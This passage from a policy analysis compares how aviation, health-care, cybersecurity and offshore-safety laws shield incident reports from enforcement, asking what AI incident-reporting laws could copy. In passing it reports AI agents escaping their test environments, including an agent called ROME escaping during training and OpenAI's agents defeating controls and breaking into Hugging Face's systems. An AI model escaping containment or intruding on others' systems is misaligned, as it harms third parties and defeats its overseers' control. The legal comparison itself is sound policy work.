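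Under this rule, California could not have used OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents in its case if the figure had come from a federal report. Prosecutors could still prove a violation from information "obtained independently of the report", such as a victim's server logs. This wording suggests they could not use evidence they found only by following the report's leads, which would give the developer something close to derivative-use immunity. The bill does not say who would have to prove where the evidence came from, although the protection in *Kastigar* depended on that burden.

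The federal bill's limits apply only to information submitted under it, so California could still use a report that the developer had filed on the same incident under SB 53. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services prevent this by accepting compliance with a federal law that is at least as strict, but the office would not have to do so.

The exceptions are also wide. The Commerce Department could use a report to check whether the developer had met its reporting duties, and violations would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. Any agency could use one "to respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. The Commerce Department would receive the reports, and it also enforces export controls. It could argue that an order like the June directive against Anthropic responded to a risk revealed in a report and did not regulate the company. A court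 might reject that argument, because almost any action against a dangerous model could then count as a response to risk, which would leave the limit with little effect.

The Commerce Department would also have to notify ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of the reports, within 48 hours in the most urgent cases. The rule would not prevent a senator from questioning a company's executives about an incident, because a committee hearing is not an enforcement action.

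The protection for internal documents covers only material that a company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. Most internal reviews also serve to repair the system and decide whether anyone broke company rules, so they would not be protected. The engineer's account would not be protected either, because she wrote it the morning after the break-in, before anyone had begun a report. A careful company might respond by running two reviews, one for the government and one for its own use, and writing down as little as possible in the second.

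Both parts of the rule protect "the covered model developer", which the bill defines as any "person or entity" that develops or trains a covered model. The engineer's lawyer could argue that she is such a person, but the argument is weak. The Commerce Department would designate developers, each of which would have to file reports and face the daily penalties, and legislators can hardly have meant that for every engineer. Read naturally, the bill would let prosecutors use her employer's report against her in a criminal trial, and would let immigration officers and the Commerce Department's export-control staff use it too.

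It could also put more people's names in government files. Each report would have to include any "known or suspected threat actor", so a developer that suspected an employee of copying its weights would have to tell the government. Even if the suspicion proved wrong, the rule would protect the company but not the employee. The Commerce Department could summon staff to testify under oath about whether the company had complied, and an engineer who answered without claiming the privilege against self-incrimination would have no immunity.

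Private lawsuits might expose her further. The company whose records her agent copied could not obtain the report for a suit against her employer, but it could sue her, request the report in that case and read out the passage about the skipped check.

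## How does aviation keep safety reports out of enforcement?

The United States protects most pilots' safety reports by keeping the pilots' names from the regulator. Pilots send accounts of their own mistakes to the space agency NASA, which removes the names. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, has promised not to ask for the reports or use them. This arrangement has been in place since 1976 and covers only minor mistakes, not accidents or crimes. Courts have given crash victims' lawyers access to reports from a separate set of programmes that airlines help to run.

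### One pilot's report

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who used to fly himself around California, describes flying through a corner of Class B airspace, the busy zone around a major airport that pilots need permission to enter. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out, so he thought he had permission. Nobody was hurt, but another pilot could misunderstand the same instruction with an airliner nearby.

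Accascina reported his mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs. The FAA's advisory circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. A pilot writes an account on a form that includes an identity strip with his name and contact details. NASA screens the report, and an analyst may call him with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to him as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete anything in the account that could identify him or anyone else involved.

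After NASA returns the identification strip to the pilot, a court order to NASA would produce only a report without a name. NASA therefore protects pilots less by resisting subpoenas than by not keeping their names. Because pilots give their names at first, analysts can ask follow-up questions, which a fully anonymous scheme rules out. The FAA stated in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

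One of the FAA's own regulations also bars it from using these reports, "or information derived therefrom", in enforcement. This resembles derivative-use immunity, except that it binds only the FAA. The only thing stopping a prosecutor or a crash victim's lawyer from using a report against the person who filed it is that the person's name is missing.

The FAA could still learn from radar that Accascina's aircraft had crossed the boundary. According to Air Facts Journal, it usually opens cases on information from sources other than the reports. The pilot could then produce his strip and ask the FAA to waive the penalty. The FAA would impose no fine or suspension if he met four conditions:

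- He broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event involved no crime or accident, and did not show that he was unfit to hold a licence.
- The FAA had not found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- He could prove that he had reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when he knew or should have known about it.

The waiver removes the penalty but not the finding that the pilot broke the rules, as the pilots' association AOPA points out. That finding would count against him if he made another mistake within five years.

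The ban on using reports in enforcement is a regulation, but the penalty waiver is a policy in a circular that the FAA says lacks the force of law. A pilot therefore has a firmer guarantee that his report will not be used against him than that his penalty will be waived.

### Accidents and crimes

NASA screens each report for accidents and crimes before it removes any names. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. These reports include the reporter's name, so NASA warns people not to submit them.

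William Reynard, then the system's director, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that his staff could not put themselves above the law by withholding evidence of accidents or crimes, so they passed such reports on. They told reporters where their reports had gone and that the protection no longer applied.

Aviation rules define an accident mainly by death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, so most mistakes fall outside the exception for accidents. The exception for crimes would cause more trouble in AI. Reynard defines criminal activity by reference to Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which covers offences such as hijacking and sabotage but also includes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. If an AI scheme copied NASA's rule, a lawyer screening the engineer's account would read that her agent had broken into another company's servers. He might send the account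 to the Justice Department with her name on it, although she probably committed no crime. An AI scheme would need a narrower exception, perhaps limited to people who intended the intrusion.

A pilot who deliberately breaks a rule without committing a crime cannot have the penalty waived, but the FAA still cannot use his report against him. Under the same rules, a regulator could penalise the engineer for deliberately skipping the check only if it learned of this from another source, such as the server logs.

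### Why the FAA gave the reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) flight hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

In 1975 the FAA started its own reporting programme and promised on the form not to discipline anyone over an incident reported within five days. Few people filed reports. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces the distrust of the programme partly to an earlier FAA study of near-collisions. Pilots and others who had supplied information for that study believed that the agency had manipulated some of the data and left some out, so they did not trust its promise of immunity.

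The FAA therefore asked NASA to act as an "honest broker". NASA had no power to punish pilots, and its scientists could use the reports in their existing research on human error in flying. Pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend the scheme to their members after winning some changes, such as the removal of airlines' names from the database. The scheme opened in April 1976.

The first version of the waiver was much broader than today's. If anyone reported an incident in time, the FAA waived discipline for everyone involved. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing the waiver. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the waiver had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots, while the agency had completed 324. He also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

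Representative John Burton, who chaired the subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, disputed Bond's figures. He found that in more than a quarter of the blocked cases, the FAA had missed its own 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether a report existed. Bond agreed to a compromise, which took effect that July. The FAA would waive the penalty only for the person who filed the report, and only if that person could prove filing it and had no earlier violation. In return, the FAA amended its regulations to include its promise not to use the reports.

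Reynard thinks the broader waiver would eventually have caused the reporting system to fail. He also thinks such a system could start without a waiver of penalties, but not without a ban on using the reports for enforcement.

### Airline programmes

An airline cannot retrain a pilot without knowing who made the mistake. To address this problem, the FAA, American Airlines and its pilots' union set up the first Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) in 1994, and other airlines followed. Each programme operates under a memorandum of understanding between the FAA, the company and, usually, a union.

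A committee with a member from each party reviews every report. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, if the members unanimously accept a report, the FAA generally takes no action against the employee, and the committee proposes a remedy, such as training. If the committee rejects the report, the FAA may take enforcement action against the employee. FAA guidance also tells companies not to discipline employees based on their reports. NASA cannot offer this protection, because an airline that learned of a pilot's mistake from another source would have no obligation to NASA.

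The union's seat matters because the other two members represent bodies that can punish the pilot. An AI scheme modelled on this one would have to create a role for a staff representative, or an engineer who reports an incident would face her employer and a regulator alone.

Under a separate FAA programme, an airline that finds a violation of its own, reports it promptly and corrects it can usually avoid a fine. If the airline loses this protection, its pilots' protection is not affected, and the airline cannot give up a pilot's protection in exchange for leniency.

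### Europe's duty to report

In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, maintenance staff and others to report listed types of event within 72 hours. Most report to their employer, which has another 72 hours to tell the authorities. People can also report other events voluntarily.

The regulation combines this duty with four protections:

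- Governments may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they know about only because someone reported them.
- Authorities may not use a report against the reporter, or anyone named in it, in disciplinary or administrative proceedings.
- Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report.
- Each country must name a body to which staff can complain if an employer breaks these rules.

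The protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. An engineer who skipped a routine check because she was late would probably still be protected, so her employer could not dismiss her over her own report. Under the American system, that protection would depend on whether her employer had agreed to it.

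The main gap is criminal law, which the regulation leaves to each country. The regulation requires aviation authorities and prosecutors to agree in advance on how to balance justice with the supply of safety information, but a prosecutor can still open a case.

The EU's AI Act requires incident reports but lacks the limits on what authorities may do with them. European lawmakers could copy those limits from existing EU aviation law.

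### Two crashes and two rulings

NASA's reports are of little use to a crash victim's lawyer because they don't name the airline or the pilot. But an airline that runs its own programme has detailed reports that might show it knew about a danger.

In December 1995 an American Airlines flight crashed near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The victims' families sued, and American withheld 23 documents that came from its new reporting programme. Judge Marcus, of a federal court in Florida, recognised a new privilege for them in *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995* (1997).

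Marcus reasoned that pilots would hesitate to report if opposing lawyers could use their words against the airline or their colleagues, even if a court order hid their names. He also thought the families would lose little, because without the programme most of the mistakes pilots reported would never have been recorded. The families replied that an airline could hide its knowledge of a hazard by having pilots report it only through the protected channel. Marcus called this concern legitimate but assumed that regulators, controllers or airlines would record serious errors elsewhere.

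He also said the families could overcome the privilege if they showed a specific need for the documents and could not get the information elsewhere. He gave the example of reports from before the crash that might show American already knew of hazards around Cali.

In August 2006 a Comair crew in Lexington, Kentucky, took off from the wrong runway, which was too short, and 49 people died (NTSB, *Attempted Takeoff From Wrong Runway Comair Flight 5191*). The victims' families claimed that Comair had known of earlier runway mistakes at Lexington and elsewhere, and asked for its pilots' reports. Comair refused. The FAA, a national pilots' union and Southwest Airlines supported it in court (Claims Journal, 2008).

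In *In re Air Crash at Lexington, KY, August 27, 2006* (2008), Judge Karl Forester ordered disclosure of Comair's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) reports. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) summarises his reasons. Congress had protected such reports only from release to the general public, which did not include lawyers bound by a confidentiality order. FAA regulations, adopted after the Cali ruling, also allowed disclosure under a court order or for a criminal investigation. Comair argued that its programme would "wither and die" without a privilege, and Forester replied that it should take that argument to the FAA or Congress.

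By early March 2008, the plaintiffs had questioned nine witnesses, including Comair's safety director and chief pilot, without seeing the reports (AIN, 2008). Comair handed over the reports that month, after the plaintiffs had asked the court to punish it for the delay.

Judge Marcus weighed the effect on safety and created a privilege himself, while Judge Forester left that choice to Congress. Courts in Colorado and New York had already reached Forester's result, and Marcus's ruling did not bind other courts. But the Lexington families might have won under Marcus's test too, because they wanted the reports to prove earlier knowledge, which he had given as an example of a use that could justify disclosure.

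A 2012 statute bars the FAA from disclosing airline safety reports to the public. According to the U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information*, it also binds other federal agencies that receive the reports from the FAA. The statute restricts officials, so it does not settle whether a court can order an airline to hand over its own copies.

Employees sometimes want these reports too. Flight Safety Foundation describes a Canadian case in which lawyers for a dismissed flight attendant obtained confidential safety data from her airline. A strict privilege for the company could therefore hurt an employee of an AI developer who needed its incident reports to show the real reason it dismissed her.

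### The Concorde mechanic

France's prosecution of an American mechanic shows how far criminal liability can reach after an accident. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde ran over a metal strip on a Paris runway, caught fire and crashed, killing 113 people. Investigators traced the strip to a Continental Airlines jet that had taken off minutes earlier. John Taylor, a Continental mechanic in Houston, had made the strip from titanium instead of the metal the manufacturer specified.

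In December 2010 the court convicted Taylor and Continental of involuntary manslaughter. It gave Taylor a 15-month suspended sentence and fined the airline. In November 2012 an appeals court cleared both of criminal liability, finding that Taylor could not have imagined that the strip would cause such a disaster. It still ordered Continental to pay damages to Air France.

Like the engineer, Taylor departed from procedure during routine work, and his mistake led to harm he had not expected. He was prosecuted for years but never imprisoned. No reporting scheme described here would have protected him, because the American schemes exclude accidents and Europe's later regulation does not change criminal law.

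### How much of this would work for AI?

Lawmakers writing AI rules could most easily copy NASA's role as a public recipient. Accascina notes that the industry's proposed exchange, SAFE, would admit governments only as observers. He wants public institutions to help design it and its lessons to be published. NASA keeps individual reports confidential, but any pilot can search its database or read its monthly bulletin. If only member companies saw the lessons from AI incidents, other developers could repeat the same mistakes, as TWA's pilots did.

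Staffing such a body would be harder. NASA does not let its analysts and managers hold continuing jobs with the FAA or the airlines, and it draws on retired controllers and mechanics as well as pilots. AI is a younger industry with few retired specialists, so a public body might have to hire people who hope to return to the companies whose mistakes they read about.

The FAA's waiver would be harder to copy. The FAA licenses pilots and enforces the flying rules, so for a minor violation it controls most of the official penalties and can promise to waive them. The engineer has no licence to lose, and no single agency can promise that her employer, prosecutors, immigration officials and the company whose records her agent copied won't act against her. A pilot's minor violation is also rarely a crime, but an AI agent's intrusion can look like one from the start.

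Aviation also has more agreement on what counts as an error. Accascina entered airspace with a published boundary, and the FAA could say exactly which rule he had broken. *Beyond Predictable Paths* says the goal of AI incident reporting is still undefined, and warns that there may be "no single truth of what happened" when people and agents act together. In the engineer's case, colleagues could reasonably blame the wrong setting, the skipped check, the schedule or the agent's decision to use the open connection.

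An authority must define a violation before it can waive the penalty for committing it inadvertently, but it can learn from a frank account without deciding who was at fault. Most of what pilots told NASA had little to do with enforcement. In 1979 the managers of NASA's reporting system estimated that only about 3% of reports concerned matters the FAA was pursuing, although they had an interest in showing that the waiver did little harm.

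A reader, Justin Philip Flores, raised a broader objection based on radar in a comment on Accascina's article. Controllers can see an aircraft stray without any report, so a pilot has a reason to file before the FAA contacts him. An AI regulator that depends on what developers volunteer has no such leverage. Flores cites ROME, an agent that escaped during training at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A firewall caught it, and the company mentioned the escape only as an anecdote in a long paper. He also thinks lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies immunity after the summer's escapes.

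Accascina called this a very good point and replied only that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. His reply does not resolve the problem of leverage, but there are better answers.

Outsiders do see some AI incidents. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents without any report, so a developer cannot count on an intrusion staying secret. Governments could also require developers to keep detailed logs. The EU's AI Act already requires logs for some systems, kept for at least six months, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths*. Investigators could rely on the logs while the engineer's explanation stayed protected, much as the FAA relies on radar and leaves the pilot's report with NASA.

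AI regulators have no equivalent of radar, which also makes honest reports more valuable to them. In 1979 Bond argued that NASA's system had told the FAA little it did not already know. An AI regulator knows far less about what happens inside developers' test environments, so it would learn more from each report. But it would also give up more by promising not to use a report for enforcement, because that report might be its only evidence.

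Flores's political objection is weaker against a scheme that protects staff. He objects to immunity for AI providers, but NASA's system mainly protects individuals who admit small mistakes, and the FAA deals with airlines separately. Lawmakers could protect the engineer's account of the skipped check and still let California sue her employer over the break-in, as long as the state proved its case with other evidence.

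## How do laws in health care, cybersecurity and other sectors limit the use of reports?

Most of these laws keep a report away from civil courts and regulators but leave prosecutors some way to use it. The strongest protections cover patient-safety investigations in England and near misses on American offshore oil platforms, where an official can commit a crime by passing on a protected report. An AI developer could already claim some of the protections in American cybersecurity law, more easily if it was the victim of an attack than if it was the source.

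### Patient safety reports in American hospitals

Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005 so that hospitals could pool reports of medical mistakes without supplying evidence to patients' lawyers. Hospitals and other providers send the reports to patient safety organisations listed by the federal health department, which analyse errors and advise on preventing them.

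The act creates an evidentiary privilege for "patient safety work product", which includes analyses and spoken statements prepared for one of these organisations. The U.S. Code protects this material from subpoenas, discovery and use in professional disciplinary hearings, in both state and federal proceedings. A hospital cannot waive the protection alone, because every provider identified in the material must agree. A nurse identified there can therefore block a waiver, whereas the engineer could not stop her employer from waiving its lawyer-client privilege.

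The privilege does not cover the patient's chart or any other record that exists separately from the reporting system. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code, sending a copy of such a record to a patient safety organisation does not make it privileged. For an engineer, the equivalent records would be the server logs.

Prosecutors can obtain protected information only if a judge first examines it in private and finds that it contains evidence of a criminal act, is material to the case, and is not reasonably available elsewhere. A separate, looser exception lets someone who holds the information give it to the police if they reasonably believe that it relates to a crime and that the police need it. The information stays privileged in court, but nothing in the act expressly stops detectives from following leads from it.

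The act also forbids a provider from dismissing or demoting someone for reporting in good faith. An employee punished this way can sue for reinstatement and lost pay. But the ban only covers punishment based on "the fact that" she reported, so a hospital can still dismiss a nurse for the mistake she reported. An AI law with the same wording would not protect the engineer from dismissal for a mistake.

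### How state courts narrowed the privilege

Many states require hospitals to report serious errors, and hospitals began to argue that the federal privilege covered the paperwork. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the family of a woman who died after spinal surgery asked for a hospital employee's report about the event. Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled that the privilege did not cover a report that state rules required the hospital to create. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the court softened the rule, allowing hospitals to collect information inside the protected system as long as they also gave the state what its rules required.

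Florida voters amended the state constitution in 2004 to give patients access to records of "adverse medical incidents". In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the state's Supreme Court held that the federal Patient Safety Act did not override that right, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the hospital's appeal. Other courts have enforced the act's privilege for such reports. In 2012, for example, an Illinois appeals court refused to let state regulators obtain Walgreens' reports of its pharmacists' medication errors.

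These rulings matter for AI because states already require developers to file reports. If Congress copied the 2005 act for AI incidents, a state court could hold that the federal privilege did not cover a report required by California's SB 53. A developer would then need two sets of documents, with its frank accounts kept in the protected system.

### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

RaDonda Vaught was a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. On 26 December 2017 she went to get a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient waiting for a scan. Vaught could not find the drug in the electronic medicine cabinet, so she overrode the cabinet's restrictions and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She missed several warnings that she had the wrong drug, and Murphey died the next day.

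Vaught admitted the mistake to the hospital as soon as she learned of it. The hospital fired her the following month and did not report the error to the state. The county medical examiner, who had not heard about the vecuronium, recorded the death as natural.

The case reached the authorities about ten months later through an anonymous complaint. Federal inspectors visited the hospital and published their findings, and Tennessee prosecutors charged Vaught in February 2019. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Tennessee's nursing board had at first taken no action but had revoked her licence by then. The hospital submitted a plan of correction to the inspectors and faced no criminal charge.

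Her incident report does not appear to have started the case, and prosecutors probably did not need it to win. The cabinet had recorded which drug she took and that she had used the override. Jurors also heard a recording of her interview with state investigators, in which she accepted responsibility. The 2005 act covers neither the cabinet's records nor the interview. If prosecutors had asked for her report, a judge could have refused because the same information was available elsewhere.

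Many nurses nevertheless took the conviction as a warning against admitting mistakes. They had some reason to, since Vaught had answered everyone's questions candidly and her answers helped to convict her. A privilege for the first report would not have changed that. She needed either protection from prosecution for an honest error or a lawyer who would have advised her to decline the interview.

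Kentucky's legislature responded in 2024 with a law that protects health workers themselves rather than their reports. It makes them immune from criminal liability for harm they cause while providing care, except for gross negligence and wanton, wilful, malicious or intentional misconduct. Under such a law, people would dispute whether the engineer's skipped check was gross negligence, as they would have with Vaught's override.

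### England's safe space

English law protects what health care staff tell safety investigators. The Health and Care Act 2022 set up the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which began work in October 2023 and examines serious safety risks without assigning blame. Information it holds for an investigation is "protected material", and disclosing it without permission is an offence. Patients' lawyers cannot normally use the body's published reports to prove liability.

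The main exceptions are narrow. The chief investigator may disclose material to deal with a serious and continuing risk to safety. Anyone else who wants the material, including the police in an ordinary criminal case, must persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the possible harm to safety and to people's willingness to speak to future investigators. The American act of 2005 does not require judges to weigh either harm.

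This protection applies to what people say in interviews, so it covers a junior nurse as well as the hospital, but it does not cover the hospital's own files. If Vaught had made her mistake in England, the police could still have seized the medication cabinet's records and questioned her themselves.

In 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended making England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body a separate branch of the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals and can prosecute them. The legal limits on disclosure could survive the move, but staff would be speaking to colleagues of the people who might prosecute their employer.

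### The 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects technical warnings more than accounts of what went wrong. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the method an attacker used to get past a security control, which companies may share with each other and the federal government. The U.S. Code bars lawsuits against private entities for sharing these indicators in line with the act. This protection covers only the sharing, so a customer whose data leaked can still sue over the leak.

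The act allows information given to the federal government to be used "solely" for listed purposes. Federal, state and local authorities may not use it to regulate a company's "lawful activities" or to bring enforcement actions over them. The word "lawful" weakens this protection, because a regulator could argue that a break-in was not a lawful activity.

Prosecutors can use indicators much more freely. The list of permitted purposes includes investigating and prosecuting computer fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets, the federal crimes most likely to be involved when an AI agent breaks into a system or someone steals a model's weights. The list does not include immigration decisions or export-control fines. An immigration officer would have to justify using an indicator under one of the permitted purposes, such as identifying the source of a threat.

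Indicators that a company submits through the Department of Homeland Security's system go automatically, in real time, to a group of federal agencies that includes the Justice and Commerce Departments. Before submitting them, the company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. It would normally have to remove the engineer's name under this rule, unless it suspected that she was the threat.

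The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is in force as of late November 2026, but Congress extended it only until 11 December, in a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). It has already lapsed twice, from 30 September to 12 November 2025 and for several days after 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*).

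A ten-year extension of the cyber information-sharing law has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it. He wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House has put an extension to 2035 into its annual defence bill, along with a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked Congress on 1 November to keep the extension.

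Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share cyber threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing among existing participants. He thought the uncertainty may have discouraged new ones. AI developers starting a scheme in 2026 would be newcomers, and their lawyers would have to advise them on a protection that could expire within weeks.

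### The 2022 cyber incident reporting act

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies to report serious attacks on their systems within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Reports will go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA's proposed rule would require about 316,000 organisations to report, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*.

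CIRCIA's reporting duty has not begun. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

Congress offered two main protections in return. The first is a limited-use rule. Under the U.S. Code, no federal, state, local or tribal government may use information "obtained solely through reporting" to CISA to regulate the company that reported or to bring an enforcement action against it. The rule does not apply to a government body that lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA. Companies regulated by such a body could file one report instead of two, but they would lose this protection against it.

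CIRCIA's second protection covers the report itself and any record created for the "sole purpose" of preparing it. Neither may be "received in evidence, subject to discovery, or otherwise used" in any trial, hearing or other proceeding. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act uses a similar test for internal records. His bill would keep a report out of cases against the developer, while CIRCIA's ban applies no matter who the case is against. If CIRCIA covered the engineer's break-in, prosecutors could not read her employer's report to a jury, and government lawyers could not produce it at a deportation hearing.

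Officials could still use a report to build a case. CIRCIA's list of permitted uses includes "investigating, disrupting, or prosecuting an offense arising out of a cyber incident" that a company reported. Together with the ban on using reports as evidence, this seems to mean that an FBI agent may learn from a report that someone skipped a check, then prove it with messages and witnesses. This protection is much weaker than the derivative-use immunity upheld in *Kastigar*.

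CIRCIA also gives companies an incentive to report before they are forced to. If CISA suspects that a company has hidden an incident, it can ask for information, and according to the U.S. Code the answers receive the same protection as a report. If the company fails to answer adequately, CISA can issue a subpoena. CISA may then give the subpoenaed information to the Justice Department or a regulator for use in a prosecution or enforcement action.

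### Why Australia chose limited use

Australian officials had complained for years that hacked companies called their lawyers before they called the government. In 2021 Rachel Noble, then head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, told a parliamentary committee about a company that was slow to share information while its network was down. Two weeks into the attack, her staff could still give the company only general advice. Attackers struck it again three months later.

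Business groups wanted a safe harbour that would shield companies from liability if they cooperated. The Australian government rejected this when it consulted on new laws in late 2023, after breaches at the telecoms company Optus and the health insurer Medibank had exposed the data of millions of people. It said companies must remain accountable for breaking the law and regulators should keep their ordinary powers to investigate. Officials needed technical information quickly, and promising that regulators would not use it as evidence was enough for that purpose.

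Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 and a companion act limit how the government can use companies' reports of cyber attacks. The limits cover information that a company voluntarily gives the National Cyber Security Coordinator or the Australian Signals Directorate. Officials may use it for "permitted cyber security purposes", such as helping the company or protecting critical infrastructure. They may not use it to investigate the company for breaching civil or regulatory law, or to take enforcement action over the breach. The same limit applies to other agencies that receive the information.

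Criminal law is an exception here too. Officials may use the information to investigate a crime, but courts generally cannot admit it as evidence against the company that supplied it. A regulator can also use its own powers to obtain the same facts. The limit covers only the information the company handed over, and its underlying records are not privileged.

Employees get less protection than companies. The bar on using reports as evidence protects the "entity" that suffered the incident and supplied the information, so it would not clearly stop prosecutors from using a company's report against its staff. A safe harbour for companies would probably have had the same gap.

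### Europe's notification clauses

European cybersecurity laws promise much weaker protection. The NIS2 directive, which requires operators of important services to report serious incidents, provides that "the mere act of notification shall not subject the notifying entity to increased liability". The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar clause that also explicitly covers individuals. Since September 2026, the act has required makers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting.

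These clauses stop a court from treating the act of reporting as an admission of fault, but they do not stop an authority from using what the report contains. If a company reports that attackers got in because it had ignored a security update, a regulator can fine it for ignoring the update. Germany's rule on data-breach notifications goes much further by keeping the notification itself out of fine proceedings.

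NIS2 also requires a cybersecurity authority to inform the data protection authority if it learns of a failure that may involve a breach of personal data. The data protection authority can then impose its own fine. The European clauses would give the engineer almost no added protection, because nobody would prosecute her just for notifying.

### Near misses on offshore oil platforms

After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the American offshore safety regulator wanted to learn about near misses. It asked the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which has no power over oil companies, to collect reports of them through a confidential scheme called SafeOCS.

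The bureau collects the reports under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, a law written for official surveys. Information that people give under a pledge of confidentiality may be used for "exclusively statistical purposes". It may not be used in identifiable form for regulation, law enforcement or court cases unless the person who supplied it consents. An official or contractor who wilfully discloses it can face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The 2005 patient safety act sets only a civil fine, originally capped at $10,000, for disclosing identifiable material.

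The law has no general exception for criminal investigations. Prosecutors never receive the report, so it gives them no leads either. The scheme can also take compulsory reports. For example, oil companies have had to report failures in certain well-control equipment to it. A legal duty to report can therefore coexist with a strict ban on enforcement use.

The statistics act is weakest in protecting the copy of a report that the company keeps. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand a company's own copies of its confidential census returns. Congress changed the census law the following year to protect such copies, but the statistics act has no clear equivalent. An oil company that saves a copy of its near-miss report may therefore have to produce it in a lawsuit.

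### The laws compared

These laws differ most in how they treat criminal cases, evidence that investigators find by following a report, individual staff, and sharing between agencies.

| | Criminal cases | Evidence found through the report | Individual staff | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US patient safety act | Only if a judge finds three conditions met | Not expressly barred | Named providers must agree to a waiver; no dismissal for the act of reporting | Limited; the privilege continues |
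| England's safe space | Police need a High Court order | Blocked unless the court orders disclosure | Covers anyone who speaks to investigators | An offence without legal permission |
| US 2015 information-sharing act | Allowed for listed crimes, including hacking | Allowed for the same crimes | Company must remove unrelated personal details | Automatic among several federal agencies |
| CIRCIA | Allowed for investigation, not as evidence | Allowed | Ban on evidence applies whoever is on trial | Allowed to federal agencies for listed purposes |
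| Australia's limited-use rule | Allowed for investigation, generally not as evidence against the company | Allowed for crimes | No clear protection | Allowed, with the limits attached |
| EU notification clauses | No limit | No limit | Little practical protection | Sometimes required |
| Offshore statistics law | Barred without consent | Blocked, since prosecutors do not receive the report | Covered if the report identifies them | A crime if wilful |

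The cyber laws let one report serve several purposes, with rules meant to keep those uses separate. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may instead need several reporting systems with one goal each. The offshore scheme is close to that design. Its drawback is that the regulator gets figures and general lessons but does not learn, for example, which platform nearly caught fire.

Governments seem most reluctant to give up criminal cases when the reported event is usually itself a crime. The company reporting a cyberattack is normally the victim and wants the police to catch the attacker, so a broad exception letting prosecutors use the reports does the company little harm. When an AI agent escapes, the developer can't be assumed to be a victim, and the same exception would let investigators pursue the developer and its staff.

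### Could an AI incident already qualify?

The theft of a model's weights fits the cyber laws best. National Law Review describes a reportable incident under CIRCIA as one that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" a system or the information on it, which would include copying weights without permission. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors covered, and the rule will generally apply to companies above a size threshold, so a large developer would probably have to report such a theft and would receive the law's protections. Its employees would be less protected, since prosecutors could use the report to look for an insider.

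CIRCIA is harder to apply to an attack by an AI agent, because its reporting duty falls on the organisation that suffers the incident. In the July 2026 breach, that was Hugging Face. A report from Hugging Face would be protected as a document, but the ban on regulatory use covers only the company that reported. A regulator could therefore use information in the report to act against OpenAI. OpenAI might argue that it had also suffered an incident, since the agents defeated the controls on its own test environment.

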